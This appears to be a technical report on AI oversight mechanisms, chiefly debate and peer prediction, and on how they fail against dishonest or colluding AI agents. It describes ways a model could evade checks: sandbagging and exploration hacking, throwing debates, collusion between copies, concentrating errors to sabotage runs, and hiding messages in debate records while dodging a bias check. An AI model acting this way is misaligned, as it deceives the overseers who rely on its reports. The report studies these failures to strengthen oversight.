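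Nobody has yet worked out which practical questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions either have a stable argument, as in empirical science, or allow a formal proof. A typical software review would involve both kinds of question, and an overseer would need to know in advance which kind each part involves.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These theorems treat human judgment as the standard of truth, at least at the last step of the argument. Suppose the judge in the 293-debate example makes a random mistake in 1% of final checks. An honest Alice then has about a 95% chance of losing at least one debate, so an overseer who rejects her after a single loss would reject nearly every true claim.

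The overseer could count Alice's losses instead. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of the debates, and a dishonest Alice would lose at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 99% reliability takes roughly 1,500 debates, about five times as many as with a perfect judge.

That calculation assumes that Bob picks sub-claims at random as prescribed. A dishonest Bob who knows where the judge tends to go wrong can steer every debate towards those points, and an honest Alice could then lose every debate. Since an honest Bob follows a fixed formula, ordinary software could pick the sub-claims instead wherever it can compute the weights. This would stop a dishonest Bob from choosing them, but it would not correct the judge's mistakes.

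Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because repetition doesn't average them out. Irving has warned that if humans are systematically biased, the safety argument for debate can fail even before training is considered. His example is that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, where people tend to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. Two debaters who knew of this optimism would have no reason to argue against it if they could not change the judge's mind.

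In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies for judges' mistakes, such as taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to judges who do well on independent tests, and training judges. Voting helps with mistakes that differ between judges but does little about a bias they share. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers to some limited set of questions.

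### More than two debaters

All of these guarantees are for two debaters. An overseer might want a third in case Alice and Bob are both unreliable, but with three, the zero-sum argument no longer protects the honest debaters, as the false accusation example showed.

Irving and colleagues sketched a version of debate with many agents, in which each step has its own pair of agents and the judge decides which of the two made the better statement. An agent at step seven then has no stake in defending a lie from step two. But scoring individual statements in the middle of an argument is harder than deciding who won overall, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. Rewards across different pairs may interact in ways that the two-player theory doesn't cover. Equilibria are also harder to find, since fast algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum games but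 no fast general method is known for games with three or more players.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a third debater could reduce the amount a judge has to read. The debate theorems do not address the separate question of whether three debaters can keep a guarantee of honesty when one of them deviates.

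## Debaters with goals other than winning

Debate guarantees hold against any opponent, but only if at least one debater is honest and tries to win. Zero-sum rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other's lies, but they don't ensure that the debaters' goals are opposed, because a debater may want something besides the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and Bob, whose job is to attack false claims, also gains $s$ whenever a false claim passes. If he can expose a lie, he gets 1 for exposing it and $s-1$ for staying silent, so he stays silent whenever $s$ is more than 2.

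### Throwing the debate

In the prime-counting example, Alice claimed that there are seven primes up to 16, with four up to 8 and three above 8. Of the two smaller counts, only the one above 8 was false. If Bob picks the range from 1 to 8, Alice can tell the truth from then on. The judge then confirms something true, such as that 7 is prime, and Alice's false total of seven passes.

Sensitivity-limited debate fails in the same way if Bob never objects that Alice's argument is too fragile and always picks a sub-claim that is true. When Alice cites 66 papers and at least 17 of them don't support her, up to 49 still do, so he has plenty to choose from. In the three-level example, an honest Bob had at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, and 293 debates caught it 99% of the time. If Bob instead throws each debate with probability $q$, the lie could survive $N$ debates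 with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1-q}{64}\right)^N$$

At $q=0.9$, the overseer catches the lie only 37% of the time with 293 debates and needs about 2,900 to get back to 99%. At $q=1$, the expression equals 1 for every $N$, so the false claim passes however many times the overseer repeats the debate.

If the lie is as hard to catch as the protocol allows, Bob gives up only between four and five wins in 293 of these debates by deliberately losing. In doubly-efficient debate with predictable human judgments, he would have won every debate against a false claim, so he gives up all those wins. A protocol that spares Bob the work of finding the flaw also reduces the number of wins he gives up by letting the flaw through.

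If Alice is honest, Bob doesn't harm the verdict by deliberately losing. But against such an opponent, Alice wins and earns the same reward whether or not she lies, so training her against him can't favour true answers.

The overseer avoids this problem in sensitivity-limited debate when ordinary software can play Bob's part. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to find the error himself, so software can't replace him.

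### Collusion between debaters

Collusion can be hard to tell from honest agreement, because two honest debaters may also give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that at equilibrium both debaters would try their hardest to tell the truth, even if that meant agreeing.

When rewards are not zero-sum, debaters may agree not to expose each other, a bargain that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Under zero-sum rewards, either debater can earn more by breaking the agreement.

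That temptation may be weak when both debaters are copies of one model, a common arrangement called self-play. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out that copies are likely to share goals and might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict the other. If each copy cares about their combined reward, it gains nothing by exposing the other, since the rewards always add to zero.

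Training works against collusion in self-play. When one copy of the model slips and exposes a real flaw, it wins the debate, and training makes that behaviour more likely whatever the model's goals. Brown, Kirch and colleagues therefore expect the success of collusion to depend largely on whether the debaters ever slip.

### From an honest equilibrium to an honest model

Even if honesty is the equilibrium of a debate game, a trained model may not play that equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to link the equilibrium to the model's actual behaviour. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research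 paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked results.

The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
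4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Exploration is the weak point because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes tries. In exploration hacking, a model strategically changes what it tries in order to influence its training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn to do this, though monitors detected the simple forms.

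**Convergence.** A developer could see that rewards have stopped improving and outputs look reasonable even if Bob never tries his best objections. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. Marie Buhl, replying to comments as Marie_DB, explains that this guarantee is also their answer to collusion. A debater who keeps quiet about a flaw could have earned more by mentioning it, so the developer can look for the missing reward without defining or detecting scheming.

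Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee of this kind. Buhl and colleagues suggest training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or letting a trusted model make many attempts and comparing its best results. Other ideas are to examine the network's internals, or to deliberately build models that hold back and test which training methods work on them.

They also suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence she wasn't holding back. But the test assumes that Bob is trying to win. If Bob is throwing debates, he will keep losing after more training, so Alice's reward will stay high and the test will give a reassuring result. The developer would need an opponent that doesn't share Bob's reasons for losing.

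Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training critics to point out flaws that humans have inserted. It also proposes pooling several different AIs and training them all on the best attempt any of them makes, so that one willing critic is enough. Inserted flaws don't directly cover objections that no human would think of. A critic might still mistake an inserted flaw for one of those, keep quiet, and then be trained on the objection it withheld. It is uncertain whether that would make the critic more forthcoming in general. In Redwood's experiments with models trained to perform badly without a password, training on demonstrations of good work usually restored performance well, but reinforcement learning did not produce the rapid, widespread improvement that this effect would require.

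**Correctness at equilibrium.** The second claim is about the game, so it can remain true when a model holds back, but it doesn't apply to that model, whose error rate may be far above $\varepsilon'$. Buhl and colleagues again respond with the exploration guarantee, which has to establish that the model is near the equilibrium the proof describes.

During deployment, debaters evaluate every answer and action, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. This is meant to stop a model from behaving well in training and badly afterwards. But a Bob who held back in training can also hold back here, so retraining would have nothing to correct. As an extra check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it $n$ times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition adds nothing if the checker deliberately loses every debate,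 so Buhl and colleagues ask for an exploration guarantee for the checker as well.

**Tolerance of errors.** The last claim assumes that sabotage requires at least $Z$ bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, $Z$ is 5 and the error rate is 0.1%. The agent makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. If the true error rate is 1% but poor exploration has hidden it, about 97% of runs contain five or more errors.

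An accurate error rate is not enough either, because the agent may choose when to make its errors. It could take five bad actions in one run out of five and none in the rest. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but it could sabotage 20% of its runs. UK AISI acknowledges in its alignment research agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as random, while in the worst case a model controls them strategically.

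Buhl and colleagues already assume that each error is as harmful as possible. Resetting the datacentre is meant to keep errors in different runs from building on one another, but it does not prevent several errors in the same run. Frequent retraining might prevent them if the debaters report the first few errors. Marie_DB agreed with a critic that the claim about tolerating errors was the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the agent might interfere with the retraining. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

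### Training debaters that hold back

In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested whether training stops a debater from holding back. They taught a small critic model to accept another model's false answers to health questions, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. When the critic accepted a false answer, the judge penalised it with probability $c$. A correct verdict always earned 1, while accepting a false answer earned $1-c$ on average, so honesty had the higher expected reward at every value of $c$ they tried, from 0.1 to 1.

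The critic initially caught 8% of the health lies. With a perfect judge, it caught 74% at the last check during training, after 6,380 steps, and was still improving. A critic without the habit had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The weaker the judge, the further the critic with the habit lagged. Every run rewarded honesty, but a small reward changed the critic only slowly.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly on every topic, then had two copies of it debate such questions. During debate training, the prompt told both copies to answer "A" to every health question and answer all others normally. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on the other topics, and more rounds of debate slowed the recovery further.

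This happened because improvement on other topics stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. Brown, Kirch and colleagues call this effect generalisation splitting. When they raised health's share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and other topics. When they removed the instruction to hold back, training on other topics alone improved health answers almost as much as answers on those topics. The original result looked like collusion, but the copies agreed less often on health questions than on others, and the judges tended to notice and penalise their attempts to hold back.

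A debater can therefore keep a bad habit through training without hiding it well. An overseer who knows which questions trigger the habit can train on more of them, but the researchers knew the trigger only because they had chosen it. They also used small models on questions far easier than the ones debate is meant for, so the speeds they measured are weak evidence about larger systems.

### Winning while serving another goal

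A debater may try its best to win and give the judge no reason to doubt the verdict, yet still use the debate for something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), gives a debater two objectives. The task objective, $\Phi$, is to win. The latent objective, $\Psi$, is some other effect of the debate. The debater maximises the expected value of

$$\Phi+\lambda\Psi$$

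where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives the latent objective. It chooses only among strategies whose expected task performance is at least some level $\gamma$, which Holland and colleagues call task-admissible. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants to suggest that the damage came from neglected maintenance. It can pick evidence of danger that happens to point towards neglect.

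Holland and colleagues analyse doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human judgments, where Alice states the probability for each of $T$ randomly drawn answers. She also knows a hidden fact $Q$, which is either +1 or −1, and adds $\Delta Q$ to each honest estimate. If an honest estimate is 0.75 and $\Delta$ is 0.0004, she reports 0.7504 when $Q$ is +1 and 0.7496 when it is −1.

The verdict hardly changes if $\Delta<1/(16d)$, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up and $K\ge 1$ measures the protocol's sensitivity to small errors. If Bob is honest and both debaters base their estimates on enough samples, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the full computation would answer yes.

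The record of the debate still reveals information about $Q$. If $h$ is the initial uncertainty about $Q$ in bits, the amount revealed is

$$\Psi=\Omega\left(h\cdot\min\{1,\Delta^2T\}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". This holds when Bob is honest, Alice takes a suitable number of samples, every step's true probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, and $Q$ is uncertain enough beforehand. Until the limit is reached, doubling the number of rounds doubles the guaranteed information and doubling the bias quadruples it. The square arises for the same reason that it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tosses to tell whether a coin has a bias of $\Delta$ towards heads or towards tails.

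At $K=1$, the bias has to stay below 1/2,400, so $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, which makes this a very slow way to send a message. But Alice can only shade probabilities in the model. A debater who chooses its own arguments could be much faster. If two arguments would both win, it can use one when $Q$ is +1 and the other when $Q$ is −1, revealing $Q$ in a single debate to anyone who knows the code. Choosing at random among equally good answers would prevent this, but UK AISI lists finding a practical way to make models do so as an open problem.

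### Checking for persistent bias

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's last $W$ reports together, as well as any single report. The judge takes fresh samples for each of those steps and adds up the differences from Alice's figures, keeping their signs. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt W$, while a constant bias adds up to $W\Delta$. If Bob is honest and the claim is true, an unbiased Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. An Alice with a constant bias of at least

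$$\Delta=\frac{1}{d\sqrt W}$$

wins with probability at most 1/150, so she can no longer send her message and expect to win.

The check requires much more work from the judge. To catch biases just below $1/(16d)$, which the original protocol tolerates, the window has to cover more than 256 steps. At $K=1$, the paper's formula gives about 11 billion human ratings if every step is a human judgment, compared with 20 million for a challenge to one step. Even if a practical version needed far fewer ratings, the judge would still have to review hundreds of steps instead of one.

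A fixed window also allows smaller biases. If Alice keeps her bias just below the threshold, $\Delta^2T$ is about $T/(d^2W)$, which still grows with the length of the debate. A window that covers the whole debate limits $\Delta^2T$ to $1/d^2$, but the judge must then check every step when Bob raises a challenge.

Alice can also avoid the check by changing the direction of her bias. If she adds $\Delta Q$ at odd steps and subtracts it at even ones, the biases cancel in any window with an even number of steps, and an observer who knows the pattern can still work out $Q$. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the constant bias they study, not against other messages in the record. Their check also relies on Bob to raise the challenge, which he has no reason to do if he, like Alice, wants the judge to receive the message.

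## Scoring agents against each other's answers

A debate judge can check at least one step of the argument, but sometimes an overseer can check nothing, because nobody knows the right answer or finding it would take too much work. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules for this situation. It scores an agent's answer by how well it helps predict other agents' answers. An agent's highest-scoring answer therefore depends on what the others say, so one dishonest agent can change it.

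### Paying for matching reports

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example in which customers review a plumber. A customer thinks there is an 80% chance that the plumber is good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%. She puts the chance that another customer will be satisfied at 87% after seeing good work and 39% after seeing bad work. A website pays her $1.54 for a "good" report and $2.62 for a "bad" one, but only if her report matches another customer's.

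A customer earns $1 more on average by reporting honestly than by lying, provided that the other customer is honest. She earns $1.60 instead of $0.60 if the work was bad, and $1.34 instead of $0.34 if it was good. But if the other customer always reports good work, an honest report of bad work earns her nothing and a lie earns $1.54.

The customers can also earn more by lying together. If they all always report bad work, each earns $2.62, compared with about $1.40 on average when they are all honest. Jurca and Faltings reduce this temptation by comparing each report with at least four others and paying more when all but one of them match. Even good plumbers occasionally fail, so honest customers are more likely than colluding ones to produce a single mismatch.

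### Source, target and expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several participant models answer the same question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer is scored, and as the target, whose answer a separate expert model tries to predict. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.

The expert first estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer, then estimates it again after seeing it. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers, the source's score from expert $j$ is

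$$\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)$$

The source's total is the sum of these scores over all targets and experts. Suppose an expert initially gives the target's answer a 10% chance. If the source's answer raises this to 40%, the source scores $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If a misleading answer instead lowers it to 5%, the source scores about −0.69.

The expert sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. Qiu and colleagues measure the probability the expert assigns to the target's actual answer. The earlier examples give the expert some information about how each model tends to answer, which matters when one of them lies.

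The score removes the gain from giving identical answers. If every participant always answers "yes", an expert that knows this can predict the target without the source's help, so every score is zero.

### What the theorems cover

In their first theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related, honesty by everyone is a Bayesian equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. If only one agent lies, the expert's predictions get worse on average. The expected loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is never negative.

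Like other equilibrium results, this result covers the incentives of a lone liar but not those of the honest agents around it. The same proof extends to the honest agents if the expert knows how the liar behaves, because the expert can then predict the liar's false answers as well as the evidence allows, and an honest source still improves those predictions most. This extension is original to this report. It fails if the expert wrongly believes that the target is honest, because the source may then gain by giving whichever answer leads the expert to predict the lie.

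Models trained on different data may not share beliefs, so a second theorem lets each agent's beliefs vary within limits. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with a possible gain from lying of at most $\epsilon$, if the numbers of participants $n$ and experts $m$ satisfy

$$\min(n,m)\;\ge\;\frac{16B}{\epsilon}\,\ln\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}+\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

$k$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $B$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly one answer can change the probability of another and one on how far two agents' probabilities can differ. A large, varied pool makes it hard to gain from a lie aimed at particular agents' beliefs.

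The theorem requires a very large pool. If both limits are 1, then $B=2$ and neither kind of difference exceeds a factor of about 2.7. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts for a question with four options, and about 1.6 million of each for free text of up to 1,023 characters. The experiments used far smaller pools, so their results are evidence about the method but don't confirm that the theorem's conditions held.

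### Experiments with a deceptive participant

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and instructed one copy to answer deceptively. The only expert had 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the researchers did not use the correct answers in the scoring.

Training a model on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Then training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on a model judge's direct ratings of each answer, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

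Other experiments tested whether scores could be used to distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on the source. An expert that can answer a question alone gains little from any source, while an honest answer improves a weak expert's prediction a lot and a deceptive one does more damage than it would to a strong expert's.

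The pattern also held with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive. But the method is unreliable on single questions. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered together, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. An overseer would need to average scores over many questions before acting on them.

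The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across subjects within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A stronger expert can also make the scores less reliable. With participants of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness on individual answers was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the overseer still needs an answer key for some questions.

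### Detecting a liar and keeping the others honest

Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover unilateral deception but not collusion. In an appendix, they varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants outscored the deceptive one when there was only one, but deceptive participants scored higher when there were two or three.

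A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. Honest participants still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed only when three were.

These comparisons between different agents' scores show whether an overseer can detect a liar. An agent deciding whether to lie needs to compare its own scores for honesty and lying, with the others' answers held fixed. Qiu and colleagues also made this comparison and found that, with the small expert, agents scored higher in aggregate by being honest, whether one, two or three of the four participants were deceptive.

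This is encouraging evidence that the incentives are robust, but the researchers compared honest answers only with answers given under a general instruction to deceive. A strategic agent that knew another agent's habits could tailor a lie to those habits, and that lie might score higher than either kind of answer.

### Two reviewers and a hidden flaw

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control what agents do as well as what they report. Their designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, so the designer doesn't need an expert. Their two-agent example is easiest to follow as a code review.

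A program is safe or unsafe with equal probability. If it is safe, both reviewers find nothing wrong and have type H. If it is unsafe, one reviewer, chosen at random, finds a flaw and has type L, while the other has type H. Each reviewer reports its type and then approves or rejects the program. The overseer wants both reviewers to approve the program if it is safe and reject it if it is unsafe. Each reviewer prefers to approve the program regardless of what it finds.

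A reviewer of type H believes the other has type H with probability 2/3. A reviewer of type L is certain that the other has type H. If $\beta$ is the list of probabilities that goes with a reviewer's report, its score is

$$q=2\beta(\text{the other's report})-\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. For a report of H, that sum is $4/9+1/9=5/9$, so the score is $4/3-5/9=7/9$ if the other also reports H. The full set of scores is:

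| Reviewer's report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

When the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer of type H expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. A reviewer of type L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases.

The overseer multiplies the score by a number $\Lambda$ and cancels the reviewer's private gain from its action. If the reviewers' actions differ from those the overseer wants given their reports, both reviewers receive minus infinity. It is then an equilibrium for both reviewers to be honest and obedient. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the method works for any finite list of types, provided that each type of an agent has different beliefs about the other agents and that rewards can be as large as necessary. They call it a benchmark because the designer must know those beliefs.

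### When the other reviewer misreports

Bergemann and colleagues do not consider a deviant reviewer. The rest of this example uses only the set-up and reward rule from their paper, and the calculations are original.

The table gives a reviewer's expected score, before multiplying by $\Lambda$, for several habits of the other reviewer.

| Other reviewer's habit | Found nothing (H): honest | Found nothing (H): lying | Found a flaw (L): honest | Found a flaw (L): lying |
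|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 7/9 |
| Always reports H | 7/9 | 1 | 1 | 7/9 |
| Always reports L | 1/9 | −1 | −1 | 1/9 |

If a deviant reports that every program is fine, a colleague who has found nothing scores highest by inventing a flaw. Under the scoring rule, reporting a flaw counts as a confident prediction that the other agent will report none, and with this deviant that prediction is always correct. If the deviant instead claims a flaw in every program, a colleague who has found a real flaw scores highest by hiding it.

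The honest reviewer may only suspect the deviation. Suppose the other reviewer always reports H with probability $\varepsilon$ and is otherwise honest. For a reviewer of type H, the advantage of honesty is

$$\frac29(1-\varepsilon)-\frac29\varepsilon=\frac29(1-2\varepsilon)$$

so it stays honest only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. If the suspicion is that the other always reports L, a reviewer of type L stays honest only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. Both limits come from the same rule. A reviewer does best by reporting the type whose beliefs are closest to what it actually expects the other to report. The dividing line is a 5/6 chance that the other reports H, halfway between the 2/3 that goes with type H and the certainty that goes with type L.

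Larger rewards don't help. Raising $\Lambda$ can make the reward outweigh a reviewer's private interest in the outcome, but it multiplies the gain from a profitable lie by the same factor.

Suppose both reviewers follow the overseer's instructions about approval and can lie only in their reports. If both are honest, the overseer's decision is always right. If one always reports H and the other stays honest, the overseer misses the flaws that only the dishonest reviewer finds and is right 75% of the time. If the other then switches to its best response, always reporting L, the overseer rejects every program and is right 50% of the time. An agent's response to a known lie therefore increases the overseer's error here, whereas it reduced the error in the public-project model.

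An overseer may still be able to identify the liar by ranking reviewers by score. When one reviewer always reports H and the other is honest, the liar averages 0.61 and the honest reviewer 0.83. But the honest reviewer could raise its score to 1 by always claiming a flaw, and the ranking would then favour a reviewer whose reports contain no information.

Even a reviewer that cares only about its score can raise that score by committing to one report. If it convinces the other reviewer that it will always report L, the other's best reply is always to report H. The committed reviewer then scores 1 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. Neither reviewer can do better by changing only its own strategy.

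Adding reviewers can dilute a deviant's influence. Suppose the overseer averages each reviewer's scores against all the others, and every pair has the same joint distribution of types as before, which is possible with up to four reviewers. If one of three reviewers always reports H, another reviewer of type H scores 2/3 whether it lies or not. With four reviewers, the deviant supplies a third of the comparisons, and honesty scores higher than lying. But a third is still more than 1/6, so one reviewer that always claims a flaw gives the other three a reason to hide real flaws.

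The log score can behave differently because its expert may learn a target's habits. If the target always reports H but the expert predicts as if it were honest, a source that reports H scores $\log(8/9)$, or −0.12, and one that reports L scores $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, so a source of type H gains by lying. Once the expert has learned that the target always reports H, it predicts H with certainty whatever the source reports, so the source always scores zero. The target then gives the source no reason to lie, and the incentive to be honest has to come from the other targets.

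### When one reviewer disobeys

A wrong action does more damage than a wrong report because the rule gives both reviewers minus infinity whenever either takes an action that the overseer doesn't want. If one reviewer always does the opposite of what it is told, the other receives minus infinity whatever it reports or does, so it has no incentive to tell the truth or obey. The general version of the rule has the same effect when any agent submits a type outside the designer's list.

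A more selective deviant gives its colleague an incentive to lie. Suppose the deviant reports honestly but approves every program. If the colleague finds a flaw and reports it, both reviewers should reject the program, but the deviant approves it anyway and both score minus infinity. If the colleague hides the flaw, the overseer wants both to approve the program. Both do, so the unsafe program passes and the colleague scores 7/9.

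Any positive probability of this deviation is enough, because any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite reward. The limits for false reports, 1/2 and 1/6, are looser. In this example, the overseer can fix the problem by penalising only the reviewer whose own action was wrong. Another reviewer who obeys then keeps its score, and its incentives depend only on how the deviant reports.

### Making honesty dominant across many questions

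The scores above depend on fixed beliefs about how honest agents' reports are related. In *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, Kong (2019) avoids this by asking each agent many similar questions and measuring how the agents' actual answers are related.

With $C$ possible answers per question, the agents answer at least $2C$ questions, so four are enough for yes-or-no questions. The overseer splits the questions into two groups and, for each pair of agents, makes one table per group. The table counts how often the two agents gave each combination of answers, such as "yes" from the first and "no" from the second. The overseer then multiplies the determinants of the two tables, and pays each agent the sum of these products over all the other agents.

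The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of its diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. It is zero on average when the agents' answers are unrelated. If an agent changes its answers according to some rule, the expected determinant is the honest one multiplied by the determinant of a matrix $S$ that describes the rule. Because the two groups of questions are independent, the expected payment is multiplied by

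$$(\det S)^2\le 1$$

An agent that reverses 20% of its answers at random has $\det S=0.6$, so it earns $0.6^2=36\%$ of the honest payment. This factor doesn't depend on the other agents' rules, so as long as those rules are fixed, no lie can raise the expected payment, and honesty is a dominant strategy.

Under this scheme, a reviewer that reports every program as fine gives its colleague no reason to invent flaws. The reviewer's answers never vary, so the determinant is zero and the colleague scores zero on that comparison whatever it reports. Honesty is guaranteed a strict advantage only if the agent believes that at least one other agent with related information is honest.

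Dominant truthfulness does not guarantee outcome robustness. An agent that reverses every answer, calling safe programs unsafe and unsafe ones safe, earns as much as an honest agent, because its $\det S=-1$ becomes 1 when squared. Kong's definition of dominant truthfulness allows this, since it requires honesty to beat every strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers. Kong also shows that the payments can rank agents by the quality of their information, but that ranking would place the reversing agent level with an equally well-informed honest one.

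The proof also requires that the questions look alike in advance, that the agents not communicate, and that each agent use one consistent strategy for all the questions. Kong considers the last condition reasonable when agents receive the questions in independent random orders, but a deviant AI agent could easily violate it by lying only on certain topics.

The following original calculation shows the effect. Two agents each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the agents' errors are independent. One agent reverses its answers on every security question, and these make up half the total. Across all the questions, its answers are uncorrelated with an honest colleague's, so the colleague earns nothing on average. If the colleague also reverses its answers on security, the two sets of answers are correlated again and the colleague earns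 as much as it would if both agents were honest, so it has a reason to tell the same lies.

Other honest agents weaken the colleague's incentive to copy the dishonest agent's lies. With one honest agent besides these two, the colleague earns the same by copying the lies as by being honest. With two, it earns twice as much by being honest.

### When agents know more than they can report

An AI reviewer usually has more evidence than a yes or no can convey. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies agents that see a number but can report only "high" or "low". The designer announces a threshold above which an agent should report "high".

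The simplest case pays an agent for matching a randomly chosen peer. Each agent's number is the sum of a common part and a private part, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the threshold for reporting "high" is 0.1, an agent that sees 0.11 should report "high". But it sees only a 48% chance that its peer's number is above 0.1, so it does better by reporting "low". Other agents then have reason to use a higher threshold, and this continues until everyone always reports "low". A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small disturbance starts the same drift.

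One dishonest agent can cause that disturbance. Suppose five agents start with a threshold of 0, and one begins to report "low" every time. If the other four repeatedly switch to the threshold that scores best, their threshold rises to 1.05, then 3.16, then 7.4. Their share of "high" reports falls from 50% to 23%, then to about 1%, then to almost zero. These figures are original calculations from the same model.

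Frongillo and colleagues find that more elaborate rules, including Kong's, avoid this collapse under some conditions but often have only one informative threshold, which is set by the agents' information and not by the designer. Reviewers might therefore report honestly in some sense while using a different standard of "unsafe" from the overseer's. The paper's partial remedy is to ask for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and convert it to two categories afterwards, which gives the designer more stable thresholds to choose from.

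### Allowing for a share of adversaries

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, model a crowd in which a share $\alpha$ of the agents are adversaries that don't respond to rewards, may collude, and can submit anything. The rest are strategic. The goal is to make honesty nearly the best choice for each strategic agent when the other strategic agents are honest, whatever the adversaries do.

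A simple version pays each agent according to how closely its answers are related to those of a randomly chosen peer. The measure is zero for unrelated answers and at most 1. For $n$ agents and a large number of questions, Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that lying can gain an agent at most about

$$4\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)\alpha$$

With a single adversary, $\alpha=1/n$ and the limit is $4/(n-1)$. For ten agents the limit is 0.44, which is almost worthless as a guarantee because the payment on yes-or-no questions can't exceed 0.5. With 101 agents it falls to 0.04.

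A more sophisticated version makes the possible gain shrink towards zero. It compares an agent with each of its peers on a separate batch of questions, then estimates the typical relationship with an algorithm that tolerates some corrupted batches. The adversary can corrupt every batch that involves its own agents, but no others. With $K$ questions per batch, the error shrinks in proportion to $\alpha/\sqrt K$.

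The theorem as stated requires $\alpha$ to be below 1/900. To tolerate even one adversary, the overseer needs more than 900 agents and at least 900 questions. This limit comes from the estimation algorithm, and Schoenebeck and colleagues show that a better algorithm would directly improve their mechanism. They also assume that every pair of strategic agents has the same statistical relationship, and that these agents all use the same strategy consistently on every question. Adversaries, however, can lie about particular topics.

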